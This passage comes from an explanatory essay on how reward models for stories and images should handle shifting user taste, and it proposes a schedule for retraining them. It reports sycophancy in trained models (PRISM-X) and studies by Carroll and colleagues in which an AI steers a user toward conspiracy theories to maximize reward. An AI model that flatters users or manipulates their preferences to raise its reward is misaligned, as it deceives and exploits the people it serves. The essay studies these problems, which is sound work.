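Passing fashions and slow revisions are harder to deal with, because in both cases people's judgments are sincere. Suppose readers start to prefer stories told entirely in text messages. They may tire of these stories within a year, or be the first to appreciate a form that people will read for decades. For the first few months, their judgments would look the same in either case.

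One view is that current users should decide. They will read the stories, and a developer who overrules them substitutes someone else's taste for theirs. If the fashion passes, the developer can follow that change too in the next update.

The opposing view is that lasting approval should decide which changes to follow. This is close to Hume's test of time, and it allows for people sometimes regretting what they enjoyed. PRISM-X gives a reason to distrust immediate approval. The trained versions flattered users and agreed with them more than the original model did. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of this behaviour, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for length. They might not endorse that preference after a year of flattery.

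But people must make most decisions before they can know whether approval will last. Approval may also last for bad reasons, such as schools continuing to teach a book because they always have.

In some cases, the model's purpose can determine which changes to follow. An app that suggests a story for tonight can reasonably follow its current users' tastes, because a mistake affects one evening and next month's update can correct it. A filter for training data should follow changes more slowly, since it can remove a whole style from a generator that people will use for years.

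### When the model changes people's taste

Deciding whether to follow a change is harder when the model helped cause it. If an app shows someone only stories with cliffhangers, they may come to expect cliffhangers, and their later choices will seem to confirm that the app was right about their taste.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would hate the first exposure (−100), but it would make him value each later one at +100, for a total of +100 over three steps. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

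They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count:

| Option | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Treats successful manipulation as success |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in preferences they would have outgrown |
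| Natural shifts reward | Those they would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better ones |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the system able to do very little |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still allows influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
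| ParetoUD | Every set the person might come to have, with none served worse than by doing nothing | Sometimes only doing nothing qualifies |

Training a reward model once and using it for years resembles the initial-reward option, while following current users resembles real-time reward. Judging changes in taste by lasting approval is closer to final reward and has the same weakness, since people may approve of a change only because it has already happened.

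Carroll and colleagues find that every option either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Regular retraining does not solve the problem either, because people whose taste has changed will express their new preferences in the new data. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

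A later proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), allows a system some influence on people's preferences but limits its size and speed. It compares people's preferences under the system with what they would have been under a baseline, then limits the difference both at each step and in total. Suppose the share of readers who prefer cliffhangers would have risen from 40% to 42% without an app, but rises to 50% with it. The app accounts for 8 percentage points, which would exceed a limit of 5. Someone still has to choose the limits and the baseline.

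Experiments have since measured how AI influences people's preferences about AI itself. In two of the experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for this in future. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the effect might have been brief. To look for lasting changes, the researchers worked with OpenAI on an experiment in which people talked to an AI every day for a month. They randomly assigned people to discuss personal matters, other matters or whatever they liked. In an experiment in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that sought a personal relationship to different degrees and tracked their preferences over 20 daily sessions.

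None of these experiments concerned taste in stories or pictures, but a developer could use random assignment there too. The developer would show a small, randomly chosen group of users items that the reward model had not selected or ranked. If this group later judged the anchor set differently from other users, the reward model would be the likely cause, because outside fashions would have reached both groups. The comparison would not detect influence that spreads through the wider culture, such as a popular generator filling the internet with one style.

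### An update schedule

A team could combine these checks in a schedule like the one below. The thresholds come from margins of error, so a change larger than its threshold is probably real. A team may decide that a smaller or larger change matters for its product.

| When | Check | Act if | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| With each new generator | People compare 400 pairs of its outputs | Accuracy is more than 6 points lower than before | Add the new comparisons and retrain, keeping old ones at full weight |
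| Every three months | People say whether each of 1,000 anchor items is acceptable | The share they reject changes by more than 4 points | Move the cutoff |
| Every six months | People judge 1,000 anchor pairs again | Accuracy falls by more than 4 points, and a new panel confirms this a month later | Retrain, testing several discounts |
| Every year | Users with and without the model's selections each judge 1,000 anchor pairs | Their preferences differ by more than 5 points | Retrain on judgments from the users without them |

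The first check is timed by releases rather than a fixed schedule because new items can quickly make a model outdated, as happened with the social chatbot. It needs only 400 pairs because it is meant to detect large drops in accuracy.

Checking the cutoff every three months is sensible. At the 1.7 points a month that Chen and colleagues measured, the share of rejected items would rise by about 5 points between checks, just enough to detect with 1,000 judgments. Monthly checks of the same size would mostly measure noise. The anchor items and pairs need to stay out of the training data.

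Judging the anchor pairs doesn't take long for pictures. Bethi and colleagues recorded 10.7 seconds per comparison for paintings, and at that rate 1,000 comparisons take about three hours. Comparing stories takes much longer, so a team might use short ones or check once a year.

Once the team confirms that accuracy on the anchor pairs has fallen, it can hold back the newest month of judgments and train versions on the rest with discounts of 1, 0.95 and 0.90. If the undiscounted version predicts the held-back month best, the old judgments are still worth keeping at full weight. An app that serves current users can adopt the best-predicting version immediately. For a training-data filter, the team could wait until the change has lasted through two more six-monthly checks, which allows a year for a fashion to pass.

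The yearly action is a practical version of Carroll and colleagues' natural shifts option, since the users who don't see the model's selections show roughly how taste would have developed without it. It also shares that option's drawback. If the model has introduced people to good stories they would never have found, under this rule their wider taste will count as a distortion. Before retraining, the team should therefore ask some affected users whether they are glad their taste has changed.
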